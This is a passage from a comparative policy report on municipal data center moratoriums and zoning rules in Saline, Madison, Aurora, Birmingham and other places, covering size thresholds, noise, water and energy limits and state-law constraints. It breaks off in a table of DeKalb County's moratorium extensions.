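As of early December 2026, the City of Saline does not appear to have published draft data center rules, so there are no proposed limits on size, power, water or noise to compare with those in New Orleans or Roswell. The most recent public sign of work is from May, when the planning commission was considering clearer language on how the city declares moratoriums and how long they last. Dean Girbach, a council member who serves on the commission, said clearer language would better protect the city from legal challenges, according to WEMU's *City of Saline officials consider strengthening moratorium language* (2026).

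Such language could fix the problem with the resolution, because a council that the zoning ordinance authorizes to pause applications by resolution is following the ordinance when it does so, much as New Orleans' council did. Saline Township has considered the same approach. *Saline Twp. Taking First Steps Toward Development Moratorium* (Sheldon) describes a draft that would authorize the township board to adopt a temporary moratorium by resolution.

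But better rules for declaring a pause would do little to show progress on data centers. Girbach said that the city wanted to plan for large projects or, if the community did not want them, to be able to say "Thanks, but no thanks." Under section 207, the city can reject a particular project on a particular site, but it cannot necessarily exclude every data center.

The moratorium expires on January 12, 2027, unless the council extends it. Permanent rules need public hearings and a council vote, which would be hard to complete in the roughly five weeks left as of early December. To extend the moratorium, the council would need to show progress, and unpublished drafts or staff research could help. It would also be wise to make the extension by ordinance this time.

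If the pause lapses without new rules, the old code will apply again. City officials said in January that the code was unclear about where and how data centers could be built. Staff would have to decide whether an application fits a use listed in the code. If they refused it because the code does not list data centers, the developer could bring the kind of exclusion claim that Saline Township settled.

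Other communities in Washtenaw County have moved faster. Pittsfield Township, which paused data centers earlier in 2026, was showing residents a draft ordinance by August, according to WEMU's *Pittsfield Township considering zoning amendments to address data centers* (2026). The Eastern Echo's *Ypsilanti City Council continues data center moratorium discussion* (2026) reported that Ypsilanti had a zoning amendment scheduled for September 15 that would allow data centers in the city.

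### What state law lets a city write

Under Anema's reading of state law, a community may choose the districts where data centers can go, require case-by-case approval, and set standards for noise, setbacks and infrastructure. It may not ban them completely or block applications that meet its standards.

Anema recommends making data centers a special land use, Michigan's term for a conditional use, instead of deciding each project through a rezoning. Residents cannot force a referendum on a special land use decision, so they would lose the power that many in Saline Township wanted to use. The community would still review each project against written standards, and it could charge the developer for the consultants it needs, according to the Citizens Research Council.

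Wixom's city council ordered a review of the zoning code in November 2025 and adopted a six-month data center moratorium on March 24, 2026. The planning commission held a hearing on draft rules on June 29, according to the City of Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium & Ordinance* (2026). The draft, *An Ordinance to Amend the Wixom Code of Ordinances* (City of Wixom, 2026), covers four office and industrial districts and sets specific standards for data centers in three of them. In August the council was considering whether to finalize the rules and end the moratorium early.

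The developer of the 54-acre site sued on August 7, after the council refused to exempt it from the moratorium. *Developer Sues City of Wixom Over Data Center Moratorium* (Rajkovic, 2026) reports the developer's claim that the city used its rough site plan to write restrictions that would effectively rule out any data center. Anema had warned that extremely strict standards might count as exclusionary zoning, though he had not yet seen such a case in Michigan.

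Marion Township was more cautious. Its planner said the draft would allow hyperscale data centers in rural residential areas as well as industrial ones because the township had too little industrial land and might otherwise be accused of excluding them, according to Marion Township's *Planning Commission Meeting Minutes* (2026). The City of Saline would not need to allow them in residential areas if it has even a few industrial lots where a smaller data center could meet its standards.

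## Madison, Wisconsin, and its telecommunications category

Madison's zoning code did not define data centers either, but unlike Saline's, it had a category, "telecommunications centers," that the city had long applied to them. Under it, a developer might have built almost any kind of data center in the city's business areas. On January 13, 2026, Madison's Common Council paused larger data centers for a year. In late November, the council received a proposed ordinance that would ban any data center above 75,000 square feet.

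### An office category for buildings full of computers

Madison's code defines a telecommunications center as "an office facility" that transmits, receives, processes and distributes incoming and outgoing communications, according to Zoneomics' *Definitions and Rules of Construction*, an online copy of the code. That describes a telephone company's switching center well, but it fits a data center that trains AI models less closely, because such a center mostly runs calculations and has few office workers. A council member who co-sponsored the pause explained in the City of Madison's *Proposal to Establish a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers in Madison* that the city would still handle a data center proposal under this category because the code had no better one.

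The definition of the telecommunications category sets no limit on floor area, power or cooling equipment. The City of Madison's *Temporary Data Center Moratorium and Proposed Restrictions* (2026) says that if the moratorium ended without new rules, almost any type of data center could be allowed where businesses operate, "with very few controls in place." Planning director Meagan Tuttle said the telecommunications rules no longer reflected how the industry stores, processes and transmits data, according to In Business Madison's *Madison passes one-year moratorium on data center projects*.

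The old category did not cover every data center in Madison. A data center is the main use on three properties, two of which are in the Downtown Core and Urban Mixed-Use districts. The use table in the City of Madison's *Downtown and Urban Districts* does not list telecommunications centers, though it allows general offices in both districts by right. Staff may have approved the two sites as offices, or the sites may be older than the table. Isthmus, a Madison newspaper, reported that the city had zoned its data centers under various existing uses, which made them hard to count.

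### What prompted the vote

Nobody had applied to build a data center in Madison, but the data center company QTS had proposed a 1,600-acre campus nearby in the town of Vienna, on land that the village of DeForest would annex. Mayor Satya Rhodes-Conway cited that proposal when she explained the moratorium to Isthmus. She doubted that "acres of one-story buildings" would be the best use of land in a city with little to spare. She said a multi-story data center with closed-loop cooling that sent its waste heat to a neighboring building "might be a different situation."

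On December 2, 2025, three activist groups had called for a moratorium. In a Marquette Law School poll that October, 55 percent of Wisconsin residents said that large data centers cost more than they were worth. Rhodes-Conway said the city needed a pause because its zoning code did not define data centers as a use. She also shared residents' concerns about energy, water and sustainability, and wanted time to work out how the city's rules could address them.

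*Wisconsin Moratoria*, the state companion to Bommarito's survey, reports that the city also cited possible effects on emergency services, traffic, noise, air quality and public finances. Twelve council members co-sponsored the pause, according to Particle.news' *Madison Panel Backs One-Year Data Center Pause*. Government Technology reported that the council adopted it unanimously.

### What the pause covers

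The moratorium stops the city from issuing zoning certificates, which every new use needs before it can occupy land, a building or a tenant space. It applies to data centers and telecommunications centers that have more than 10,000 square feet of floor area and are the principal use of a property. If the council had named only data centers, a developer could have applied to build one as a telecommunications center.

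The ordinance took effect on January 24, eleven days after the vote, and expires on January 24, 2027, unless new rules take effect sooner. It covers only applications filed after it took effect, so a developer could have filed during those eleven days, but none did. New Orleans had no such gap because its council's motion stopped applications immediately.

Data centers of up to 10,000 square feet can still open under the old code. By Bommarito's figures for very large data centers, 10,000 square feet would draw 2 to 4 MW. Staff found about ten properties in the city with a data center. Three have a data center as their main use, and all three data centers are under 10,000 square feet. The other seven data centers support another business, and three of those are in a larger size range of up to 50,000 square feet. The moratorium would not have stopped any of the ten.

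If a Madison hospital wanted 15,000 square feet of servers for patient records and scans, the room would exceed the size threshold, but the moratorium would not apply because the property's main use is a hospital. Under the code, an accessory use must be on the same lot as the main use, be customarily subordinate to it, and serve its occupants. If the hospital rented 12,000 square feet of the room to outside companies, city staff could reasonably treat that part as a separate data center, which the moratorium would block. A server building on a separate lot would also be hard to classify as an accessory use.

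Ordinary zoning review still applies to exempt projects. Madison has a campus-institutional district for hospitals and universities. If a campus there has no approved master plan, a new building or addition of more than 4,000 square feet needs conditional use approval, according to Zoneomics' *Special Districts*.

Dane County, which includes Madison, set a different threshold for the towns whose zoning it controls, pausing only data centers with at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, according to In Business Madison's *Dane County Board approves data center moratorium*. Counting servers can miss a large electrical load. If each server drew 10 kilowatts, as some AI servers do, 4,000 of them would use 40 MW and fall outside the county's pause. Savannah's proposed 10 MW threshold is based directly on load, but staff must rely on the developer's estimate. Madison's threshold is based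 on floor area, which is a weaker indicator of a data center's effects than power, but staff can check it on a building plan, and the threshold is low enough that few large loads could fit under it.

### From research to a proposed ordinance

Staff began with almost no local models to copy. When the mayor proposed the pause, the League of Wisconsin Municipalities told Isthmus it knew of no Wisconsin ordinance that regulated data centers. By March 2026, the city had heard from Cloverleaf, which was interested in Madison's far east side. The company had arranged land and utility deals for Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant and another in Port Washington.

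Tuttle told residents at an online meeting on June 3 that she knew of no single property in the city large enough for a hyperscale data center. A developer might combine several properties on the edge of the city, most likely in the east, where high-capacity utilities are available. According to In Business Madison's *Regulating data centers is front and center in Madison* (2026), officials expected to propose a draft in September and hold the final council vote in December.

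Staff presented a framework to the Plan Commission on September 29 and took it to two other committees and a public meeting in October. The framework would have allowed data centers of up to 100,000 square feet. After hearing from residents, staff cut the maximum to 75,000. They also increased the distance between the largest permitted data centers and residential areas from 300 to 500 feet, and added a 300-foot buffer from other nonindustrial areas. The mayor and Alder Derek Field sponsored the resulting ordinance, which reached the council on November 24.

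### What Wisconsin cities may regulate

A Wisconsin city can decide which uses belong in a district and regulate building size, lot size, lot coverage and setbacks. According to the City of Madison, it cannot regulate how much water or energy a data center uses, where the energy comes from, or what customers pay for it. Madison's council therefore cannot adopt the closed-loop cooling requirement that Roswell's staff recommended, or require the efficient building that Rhodes-Conway described in her interview.

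The city also says its zoning code cannot treat a data center for AI differently from one for private servers or cloud storage. The city cannot require a community benefits agreement, in which a developer promises jobs or money, as a condition of zoning approval. Officials said they could negotiate such terms through incentives, and Tuttle noted that similar terms had come up in annexation talks elsewhere in Wisconsin.

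State law also limits what a city gains by making data centers a conditional use. Under 2017 Act 67, a city must grant a conditional use permit to an applicant who meets, or agrees to meet, the ordinance's requirements and the conditions the city sets. The city needs substantial evidence for its decision, and residents' general dislike of a project does not count as such evidence. In *Local Zoning Ordinance Options for Conditional Use Permits*, Ohm (2018) asks whether a given use should be conditional at all. Act 67 gives Madison a good reason to put firm limits in the ordinance rather than leave them to a hearing.

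### The proposed rules

The ordinance would add a definition of data centers to the code, update the telecommunications category, and sort data centers by floor area:

| Floor area | Permitted districts | Main added requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 square feet | Mixed-use, commercial, downtown, urban and Traditional Employment | None specific to this size |
| 10,000 to 50,000 square feet | Campus-institutional and the employment districts other than Traditional Employment | Noise plan, solid walls around equipment, and 1,000 feet from another data center of more than 10,000 square feet |
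| 50,000 to 75,000 square feet | Industrial-Limited, Industrial-General and Airport | The same, plus 500 feet from residential areas and 300 feet from certain other nonindustrial districts |
| More than 75,000 square feet | None | Prohibited |

Data centers could not be in residential districts or, in most of the city, on the ground floor of a building. The 75,000-square-foot limit applies to all the data center buildings on a lot combined, with no exceptions, according to The Madison Focal's *Madison Proposes Ban on Hyperscale Data Centers as Moratorium Nears End* (2026). A developer could not, for example, put three 50,000-square-foot buildings on one lot. Splitting the land into three lots would not help much, because the buildings would have to be 1,000 feet apart, and a circle with that radius covers about 72 acres.

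The city's summary of the rules does not specify which classes would need a conditional use permit and which would be allowed by right. According to the summary, all of Madison's existing data centers would be permitted. But one of them, with less than 10,000 square feet, is in an Industrial-Limited district, which the summary lists only for data centers of 50,000 to 75,000 square feet. Presumably the ordinance also allows smaller data centers in the industrial districts. If not, this site would need an exception or become a nonconforming use.

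The ordinance does not limit megawatts, so the city has to rely on floor area to limit power use. By Bommarito's figures, a 75,000-square-foot data center could draw 15 to 30 MW. The city could not refuse one on the grounds that it would draw 30 MW.

The noise rules depend on the city's existing noise ordinance. Before construction could start, the developer of a data center larger than 10,000 square feet would have to show in a noise mitigation plan how the facility would comply. Solid walls would have to surround mechanical equipment and emergency generators. A separate ordinance would raise the fines for daily and repeated violations.

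Staff believe the limits on size and location would keep noise to the level of similarly sized facilities already in Madison. The city has received no complaints about its existing data centers, but none is in the largest class the ordinance would permit. A 75,000-square-foot building full of AI servers would need far more cooling than most other buildings its size. The noise plan is therefore a better safeguard than the floor-area limit, if the city checks the developer's calculations.

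The middle class of data centers fits poorly with the purpose of the employment districts. Madison created these districts partly to stimulate job creation, according to Zoneomics' *Employment Districts*, and data centers employ few people for their size. The 1,000-foot rule would at least keep them from filling a business park.

### The January deadline

Rhodes-Conway said the proposal used the authority the city had, and urged state lawmakers to give local governments more. The environmental group Clean Wisconsin thinks local rules can help nearby residents but cannot address the wider effects. Its communications director, Amy Barrilleaux, said three AI data center projects in the state would together use more energy than four million homes, and that utilities were building gas plants to supply them. The group wants a statewide pause.

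A bill from Democratic lawmakers would have required data centers to get at least 70 percent of their electricity from renewable sources. As of January 2026, the Republican majority had not scheduled a hearing on it, according to WPR, the state's public radio network. Madison says it can extend its moratorium briefly to finish specific work on its own rules, but cannot extend it to wait for state rules.

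If Wisconsin's moratorium statute governs Madison's pause, the pause can last up to 18 months in total, until July 2027. Whether it does is uncertain, because the statute covers only what it defines as a "development moratorium." The village of Ashwaubenon, near Green Bay, said in its own data center moratorium, *Ordinance O6-1-26* (2026), that its pause did not meet that definition.

On November 30, the Plan Commission heard a presentation and public comments on the ordinance but made no decision. It plans to vote on a recommendation on January 11, 2027, after two other committees review the text. The council could still amend the ordinance.

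That leaves 13 days before the moratorium expires, and an ordinance does not take effect on the day the council votes. If this one takes effect eleven days after the vote, as the moratorium did, the council would have to adopt it by January 13. The council moved that quickly in 2026, when it approved the moratorium the day after the Plan Commission did. If it takes longer this time and does not extend the moratorium, the telecommunications category will again govern large data centers, and Cloverleaf or another developer could apply under it.

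## Aurora, Illinois, and Birmingham, Alabama, where rules were adopted

Like Madison, Aurora, a Chicago suburb and the second-largest city in Illinois, had a zoning code with few controls on data centers. It imposed a moratorium in September 2025 and adopted new rules six months later. Birmingham, Alabama, began its moratorium in March 2026 and adopted rules in June. Aurora now requires a public hearing even for a large data center that meets every written standard, while Birmingham dropped that requirement from its draft.

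### Aurora's data centers as warehouses

Aurora's zoning code did not define data centers, so staff treated them as warehouses and approved them by right. According to the City of Aurora's *Proposed Changes to Data Center Requirements* (2026), the city had no specific standards for data centers and required no public input or council vote. Planning director Tracey Vacek said in Illinois Public Media's *In data center hubs Aurora and DeKalb, two different approaches* that the city's first data center, built for the exchange operator CME Group in 2012, drew few complaints during approval. Noise complaints increased as bigger data centers arrived and expanded.

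Most of the complaints concern the CyrusOne data center near Interstate 88, the largest in the city. One neighbor, Laura Evans, said she could hear its chiller fans in her yard and in the shower, according to CBS News' *Aurora City Council approves proposed restrictions for new data centers*. Other residents objected to both the volume and a constant low-frequency noise (Daily Herald's *Aurora restricts where new data centers can be built*). Fox 32 Chicago's *Aurora looks to regulate growth of controversial data centers* reports that neighbors could hear and feel equipment from 1,000 feet away, while the companies told residents that the industry is quiet.

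The city could cite state noise rules against a loud data center, but staff had found those rules hard to enforce. Classifying data centers as warehouses made the problem worse, because nobody had to model the noise before the city approved the building.

### The pause of September 2025

On September 25, 2025, Aurora's council voted 10–1 for a 180-day moratorium that could be extended by one month. The moratorium stopped the city from accepting or approving applications for data centers, warehouses and expansions of existing facilities, according to The Real Deal's *Aurora hits pause on data centers amid noise pollution complaints* (2025). The council included warehouses because the code did not distinguish them from data centers.

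Aurora's moratorium let developers seek a hardship exemption if they could show that the delay harmed them unduly. Staff later cited these exemptions as a reason not to keep extending the moratorium. The old code would still have treated an exempted data center as a warehouse, so it could have avoided both the proposed standards and a council vote, according to the City of Aurora's *Data Centers*, a list of questions and answers.

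A task force of planning, sustainability, development and legal officials did the research. They met with neighboring cities, two data center companies (CyrusOne and Edged), the industry's coalition, environmental groups and the American Civil Liberties Union. They also held public meetings and ran a survey. Many respondents wanted a permanent ban, and some doubted fines would work, saying technology companies would treat them as a cost of doing business.

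Staff replied that, in most cases, a city cannot prohibit a land use outright. The planning commission nevertheless recommended keeping data centers out of two of the three districts in the staff's draft: the office, research and light industrial district, and the lighter of two manufacturing districts. Staff had received advice that this risked litigation, so they asked the council to allow data centers as a conditional use in all three, and the council did.

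The council adopted the rules on March 24, 2026, just as the 180 days ran out. City staff had already invoked the 30-day extension in case the council needed more time, according to the City of Aurora's *City Council Approves Regulations on Data Centers* (2026). The operating rules give March 25 as their starting date, and one of the city's web pages lists it as the adoption date.

### What a developer needs in Aurora now

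The new rules are in four ordinances, which cover data center zoning, warehouse zoning, building permits and the operation of data centers. The City of Aurora's *Chapter 49* (2026), the staff's zoning draft of March 13, gives data centers their own definition and row in the use table. It makes them a conditional use in the three districts and does not allow them in the others. These changes close the gap that allowed data centers to be treated as warehouses. The council lowered the draft's noise limits before adopting it, but later accounts of the zoning rules match the draft on the other main points.

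An applicant must submit four studies: a week-long measurement of existing noise, a model of the noise the project would add, a water report and an energy report. The city then publishes a notice, posts a sign on the site at least 10 days before the hearing, and mails letters at least 15 days before it. The council has the final vote. Under the staff's proposal, the letters go only to properties within 250 feet, although people who live much farther than that from CyrusOne have complained about its noise.

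According to the city's announcement of the vote, the developer of every new data center must also sign an agreement with the city that covers monitoring, record keeping and compliance. Under the draft, however, the zoning administrator decides whether to require one. A mandatory agreement would give Aurora a contract to enforce as well as an ordinance.

The definition could be read too broadly. It covers any building that houses "working servers that primarily provide" storage, management, distribution and processing of digital data. Because "primarily" describes what the servers do rather than what the building is for, and there is no minimum size, a literal reading covers even a hospital's server room, though city staff will probably treat such rooms as part of the building's main use.

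The main limits for new data centers in Aurora are:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Noise at the data center's property line | 56 dBA from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. and 46 dBA at night |
| Rooftop chillers | At least 1,500 feet from homes, schools and hospitals |
| Chillers and generators on the ground | At least 1,000 feet from homes, schools and hospitals |
| Generators | None on roofs; federal Tier 4 emission standard; mounts that reduce vibration |
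| Energy efficiency | Total energy use no more than 1.2 times what the computing equipment uses |
| On-site energy | Renewable capacity equal to 25% of peak demand, or storage that can supply 50% of peak demand for 15 minutes |
| Water | No evaporative chillers that use drinking water; at most 0.2 liters of drinking water per kilowatt-hour of computing |

### How Aurora will measure noise

The staff's draft limited noise to 59 dBA by day and 49 dBA at night. The council lowered each limit by 3 dBA, which halves the permitted sound energy. The new limits are strict for the industry, judging by the city's own FAQ. According to the FAQ, good noise control can bring a data center down to about 50 to 60 decibels near residential property lines. Aurora's night limit is now 46 dBA at the data center's own boundary, which is usually closer to the equipment.

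The limits apply to "constant-minimum" noise, which seems to mean the steady level that remains between passing trucks and other brief sounds. That suits complaints about a constant hum. But the dBA scale gives low frequencies less weight, so a data center might meet the limit and still make the deep noise that CyrusOne's neighbors describe. State noise rules still apply.

Before a new data center can open, an engineer chosen by the city has to test its sound and vibration at full operation. The developer pays the cost of the test plus 10 percent. If the results don't comply, the city can withhold the certificate of occupancy, which the operator needs to use the building. Adding noisy equipment later requires another test.

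Aurora put this test in its building code because zoning approval can come years before the equipment is installed. In one local case, a company applied for a permit to fit out its data halls more than four and a half years after zoning approval, and it took more than six and a half years to install everything. A noise model from the original application might be based on equipment that the developer never bought.

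The vibration rule in the March 13 draft requires continuous monitoring near homes "at spacing of no less than 500 feet," which sets a minimum distance between monitors instead of a maximum. An operator could comply with monitors 2,000 feet apart. Staff described the rule to the council as a monitor every 500 feet, so they presumably meant "no more than."

### Few places left to build

Council member Shweta Baid proposed an amendment to increase the distance between the equipment and homes to half a mile, but it failed. Even with the shorter distances, few places in Aurora could take a data center unless a developer tore down existing buildings, zoning administrator John Curley said, according to the Daily Herald. CBS News gives 1,500 feet for both generators and chillers, but the Daily Herald's figure of 1,000 feet for equipment on the ground matches the ordinance draft.

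Staff counted 20 vacant parcels in the office, research and light industrial district, totaling 191 acres, an average of less than 10 acres each. The two manufacturing districts had four vacant parcels larger than five acres, totaling 43 acres. On a site that small, a developer cannot put the equipment 1,000 feet from a home next door, so the site can be used for a data center only if there are no homes, schools or hospitals nearby.

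The distances may therefore keep out many of the projects that the planning commission wanted to keep out by district. A developer could argue that this comes close to the ban that staff had advised against. The distances are easier to defend than an outright ban, because they address noise, a harm that residents had documented, and because developers can still apply to build data centers in three districts.

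### Aurora's limits on power and water

If the developer's 60 MW data center were in Aurora, the 1.2 limit would require at least 50 MW to go to computing equipment, leaving at most 10 MW for cooling, lighting and everything else. The city puts the industry average for this ratio of total power to computing power at about 1.5 to 1.6. With 50 MW of computing, the water limit would allow the data center about 240,000 liters (63,000 gallons) of drinking water a day, roughly what 210 households use by the city's estimate.

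To show that companies can meet these limits, the city listed six data center operators or sites as examples, but none is shown meeting both. Meta meets the energy limit but exceeds the water limit, at about 0.24 liters. Colovore exceeds the energy limit, and LuxConnect exceeds both, the water limit only slightly. Google, Amazon and Switch meet the energy limit, but the city found no regular or widely published water figures for them. The examples therefore do not prove that a new data center can meet both limits, though one may well be able to.

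For on-site energy, the 60 MW data center would need 15 MW of renewable capacity or a battery that could deliver 30 MW for 15 minutes (7.5 megawatt-hours). One of the city's examples, a data center in New Jersey, has about 7.2 MW of solar panels on its roof and a 23 megawatt-hour battery. The battery stores about three times the required energy, but the panels have less than half the capacity that the renewable option requires. Most developers will probably choose the battery, which can help the grid during a short emergency but generates no clean power.

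A developer who shows that neither option is feasible on the site can instead buy new renewable power elsewhere on the regional grid or invest in local energy projects. The city does not allow small nuclear reactors. These requirements do more than fill the original gap in the zoning code, since the city could have defined data centers and required a council vote without regulating their power sources. Madison's officials believe Wisconsin law prevents them from adopting similar rules, while Aurora relies on its home rule power under the Illinois Constitution.

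### Rules for data centers already in Aurora

Like most zoning changes, Aurora's exempts existing buildings. The draft lets a data center that the city approved as a warehouse keep operating under that approval until its owner demolishes and rebuilds at least half of a building's footprint. Rebuilding after a fire or natural disaster does not count. The exemption also covers unfinished projects that already had zoning approval. When the city adopted the rules, it had five data centers in operation and five in development, so as many as ten may never have to meet the new noise limits.

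Aurora therefore put some rules outside its zoning code. The City of Aurora's *Aurora Responsible Data Center Ordinance* (2026) applies to every data center in the city. Operators may test generators only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on non-holiday weekdays, and no more than two at a time. By April 1 each year, they must report the previous year's energy and water use and submit independent daytime and nighttime noise tests taken at the property line. The city must publish the data by June 1.

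So CyrusOne's neighbors will get regular noise measurements, but no new limit to compare them with. A new limit might apply when CyrusOne replaces equipment, because the ordinance requires new chillers and generators to meet the zoning standards "for any Data Center Facilities developed after March 25, 2026." The phrase could mean that replacement equipment at an old data center must meet the standards for new data centers, or that the rule applies only to new data centers. On the first reading, CyrusOne would eventually have to replace noisy chillers with ones that comply, and chillers within 1,500 feet of a home might not be allowed anywhere on the roof. On the second, it could replace them with similar equipment.

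The fine for violating the operating rules is up to $1,000 per day per occurrence. One violation that lasted all year would cost at most $365,000, about 0.1% of the expected $350 million cost of one CyrusOne project in Aurora. The residents who doubted fines had some reason to, but a court can also order corrective action, and withholding a certificate of occupancy would cost a new data center much more.

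A separate chapter, the least related to land use, covers biometric privacy. Residents had worried about artificial intelligence and the misuse of personal data, so the council copied the main protections of a 2008 state law on fingerprints, face scans and similar identifiers. Data center businesses need written consent to collect this information and cannot sell it. A company officer must certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Fines run from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and people whose rights a company violates can sue.

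The city acknowledges that such data is generally collected by data centers' customers rather than by the data centers themselves. It also says that operators in Illinois should already be complying with state law. The chapter would matter mainly if the state weakened that law.

### Aurora since March 2026

There is little early evidence of the new rules' effects. Vacek said in the Illinois Public Media report that they had not stopped data centers from coming. She described Edged as very cooperative and said it was adding electric vehicle chargers as a community benefit. But Edged had already met with staff during the pause, and the report does not make clear whether its project went through the new process. One company's cooperation would not show how the rules affect developers who decide not to apply.

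Two more projects had applied when the council voted. Unless they already had zoning approval, they would have to comply with the new rules, and their hearings would be a better test of those rules. As of early December 2026, Aurora does not appear to have been sued over the ordinances or to have granted a waiver from them.

Existing operators said little in public about the rules. At the March meeting, Kevin Lennon of CME Group said that "we pride ourselves on being good corporate citizens and good neighbors." One resident worried that the strictest rules in the area would discourage other businesses too. In July, people near CyrusOne still described a constant hum despite the company's efforts to reduce it, according to WAND-TV's *Aurora residents say data center noise is disrupting daily life*. The new noise limits do not apply to CyrusOne's existing buildings, so these complaints do not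 show that the limits failed.

The first reports covering a period under the new rules are due by April 1, 2027. Mayor John Laesch called the ordinances a "reasonable start" and wants the state to pass the POWER Act, which would set statewide requirements for data centers. Lawmakers did not pass it in their 2026 spring session.

DeKalb, a smaller Illinois city farther west, has much lighter rules. It applies height and landscaping standards to its data centers but requires little else, and its city manager, Bill Nicklas, said that stopping development was not the answer. However, DeKalb's situation was easier because Meta's data center there covers 500 acres of rural land that had long been intended for industry, and the homes considered in the city's study were half a mile to a mile away.

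### Birmingham's suspension

On January 13, 2026, Birmingham's council held its first hearing on a pause on data centers. Staff proposed a 180-day pause to review the zoning code, with an exemption for projects whose developers had already submitted permit materials, according to Citizen Portal's *Council refers proposed temporary suspension on data centers to Planning & Zoning* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting. John Gordon, president of the industry group Tech Birmingham, said a pause could help if it produced a clear framework and did not signal that the city was closed to technology investment.

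The council sent the proposal to its planning and zoning committee. On March 3, the council adopted the suspension unanimously, according to *Alabama Moratoria*, another companion list to Bommarito's survey. Developers therefore had seven weeks' notice of the pause, which would exempt anyone who filed in time.

Birmingham adopted its rules a little over three months after its pause began. Its planning commission held a workshop on draft rules on March 11 and a hearing on March 18. The council held a hearing on April 28. After nearly two dozen residents raised concerns, the council voted unanimously to postpone its decision so that staff could revise the draft (The Birmingham Times' *Birmingham City Council Delays Vote Until June on Data Center Regulations*). It adopted the revised ordinance 6–3 on June 9.

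### The 20 requirements for hyperscale sites

The ordinance sorts data centers into micro, medium and hyperscale, with separate provisions for accessory data centers and fiber huts. A data center is hyperscale if it has more than 200,000 square feet or uses more than 30 MW, according to WBHM's *Data Center Dilemma* (2026). Because either limit is enough, no large building can fall between classes, as one could under New Orleans' July draft. By Bommarito's figures for very large data centers, a building would pass 30 MW at 75,000 to 150,000 square feet, so power would usually decide the class.

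A hyperscale data center must meet 20 conditions. The table groups the main ones, as described by WBHM and in the City of Birmingham's *Proposed Data Center Regulations* (2026), the staff's presentation for the June hearing.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Site | At least 5 acres |
| Distance | 500 feet from residential and urban neighborhood districts; 1,000 feet from major transit stations |
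| Cooling | Closed-loop |
| Water | Estimate of annual use, a named source, a conservation plan and proof of capacity before development |
| Electricity | Estimated peak demand in MW, including at full build-out, and any new substations or lines |
| On-site power | None as a regular source, except solar and fuel cells; batteries allowed |
| Backup generators | Only for outages, emergencies, testing and maintenance; enclosed or screened for noise |
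| Noise | Studies before and after construction |
| Notice | Certified letters to property owners within 500 feet |
| Expansion | New review if floor area, power, water, cooling, backup power or fuel storage increases |

The conditions also cover lighting, landscaping and the screening of equipment. City staff told the council that the package was "unmatched in the Southeast." They said that the Colossus data center in Memphis uses three million gallons of water a day for cooling and generates power with natural gas turbines, and that Birmingham would prohibit both.

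Some of the numerical requirements are less restrictive than they seem. Five acres is 217,800 square feet, so a single-story building of 200,000 square feet would fill almost the whole lot, and a hyperscale campus would normally need more land anyway. In the staff's presentation, the 500-foot distance applies in three of the four districts where hyperscale data centers may go, but not in the I-2 industrial district. WBHM describes the distance as a general requirement.

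Staff added the exception for fuel cells after the April hearing. Many fuel cells run on natural gas, so unless the ordinance restricts their fuel, a data center could still use gas as its regular source of power, though it couldn't burn the gas in a turbine.

Residents at the June hearing criticized the noise rules. "A noise study without a limit is simply paperwork," John Hilly told the council (quoted in Blevins, 2026, *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate*). This is slightly overstated, because both studies must show compliance with the city's existing noise regulations. But unlike Aurora's ordinance, Birmingham's does not appear to set a decibel limit for data centers.

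The definitions and districts fill the original gap in Birmingham's zoning code. The requirements on power sources, cooling and utility capacity go further, but the city put them in the zoning ordinance as conditions for a permit. Staff said that Birmingham cannot add its own rules where Alabama already regulates, and that state agencies oversee most environmental matters and power use. This may explain why the city asks developers to disclose how much power and water they will use instead of setting a maximum.

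### What the hearings changed

The April draft required a hyperscale data center in a light manufacturing district or one type of mixed-use district to get a special exception, a form of case-by-case approval, from the zoning board of adjustment (City of Birmingham, 2026). After the April hearing, staff removed this requirement for projects that meet all 20 conditions. They also added the certified letters, so neighbors would learn about a project but would no longer be entitled to a hearing on it.

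The change became the main dispute in June. WBHM (2026) reported that nobody who spoke at the nearly three-hour hearing supported adopting the ordinance without revisions. David Butler, an Oxmoor Valley resident, said that the next hyperscale developer "simply files a permit." The Alabama Political Reporter (2026) reported that the Alabama Rivers Alliance, an environmental group that approved of the water rules, also asked the council to restore the special exception. The council adopted the ordinance without the exception.

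Hunter Garrison, deputy director of the mayor's resilience and sustainability office, defended the change by saying that the city had to allow a legal land use somewhere, and that requiring a special exception for a project that met every rule could lead to claims of arbitrary zoning decisions. That risk is real if a board refuses such a project merely because neighbors dislike it. But many cities review projects case by case under written standards, and Aurora's staff chose that approach partly to reduce legal risk. Birmingham could have kept the hearing and limited the board to questions that the 20 conditions leave open, such as whether a noise barrier would work on a particular site.

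Public comment had some effect on the rules. Mayor Randall Woodfin said the closed-loop requirement came from environmentalists at public meetings. The planning and zoning committee added the 1,000-foot distance from transit stations in March, before the council's April hearing. But residents got less than the April draft had offered on the issue they raised most often in June.

### Birmingham after adoption

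Several council members responded publicly to the outcry after the vote, according to Government Technology's *Birmingham, Ala., City Council Addresses Data Center Vote*. On September 2, WBHM reported that the city was preparing to review future projects under the new rules. Neither an application for a hyperscale data center under the ordinance nor a lawsuit against it appears to have become public by early December.

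A legal dispute over a site in Oxmoor began before the council adopted the rules, so it did not start as a challenge to the ordinance. In *Public Comments on the Amended Draft Data Center Ordinance* (2026), written on May 27, plaintiffs in that case thanked the council for taking more time and warned that data centers could be among the most resource-intensive industrial uses in the city's history.

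The city's zoning and code enforcement staff are responsible for applying the rules, but the ordinance does not specify how they will monitor a data center after it opens. The city did not make anyone available when WBHM asked to speak with officials about this. The second noise study is one check. An operator that increases its power or water use beyond what the city approved needs a new review, but staff may not find out about the increase without regular reports like Aurora's.

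## DeKalb County and Minneapolis, where rules were rejected

Aurora and Birmingham ended their moratoriums by adopting ordinances. DeKalb County, just east of Atlanta, and Minneapolis also drafted rules, but neither appears to have had any in force by early December 2026. DeKalb's commissioners voted down the county's fourth draft in June. The Minneapolis council passed an ordinance on November 12, but the mayor vetoed it, and the city's moratorium expired on November 21.

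### DeKalb's 100 days become 15 months

In July 2025, DeKalb imposed its first moratorium, a 100-day halt on new and expanded data centers in the unincorporated county (the land outside any city). The board then extended it three times, according to Citizen Portal's *DeKalb commissioners extend moratorium on new data centers to Dec. 16* (2025), the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2025) and FOX 5 Atlanta.

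| Vote | New end date | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | October 16, 2025 | 100 days |
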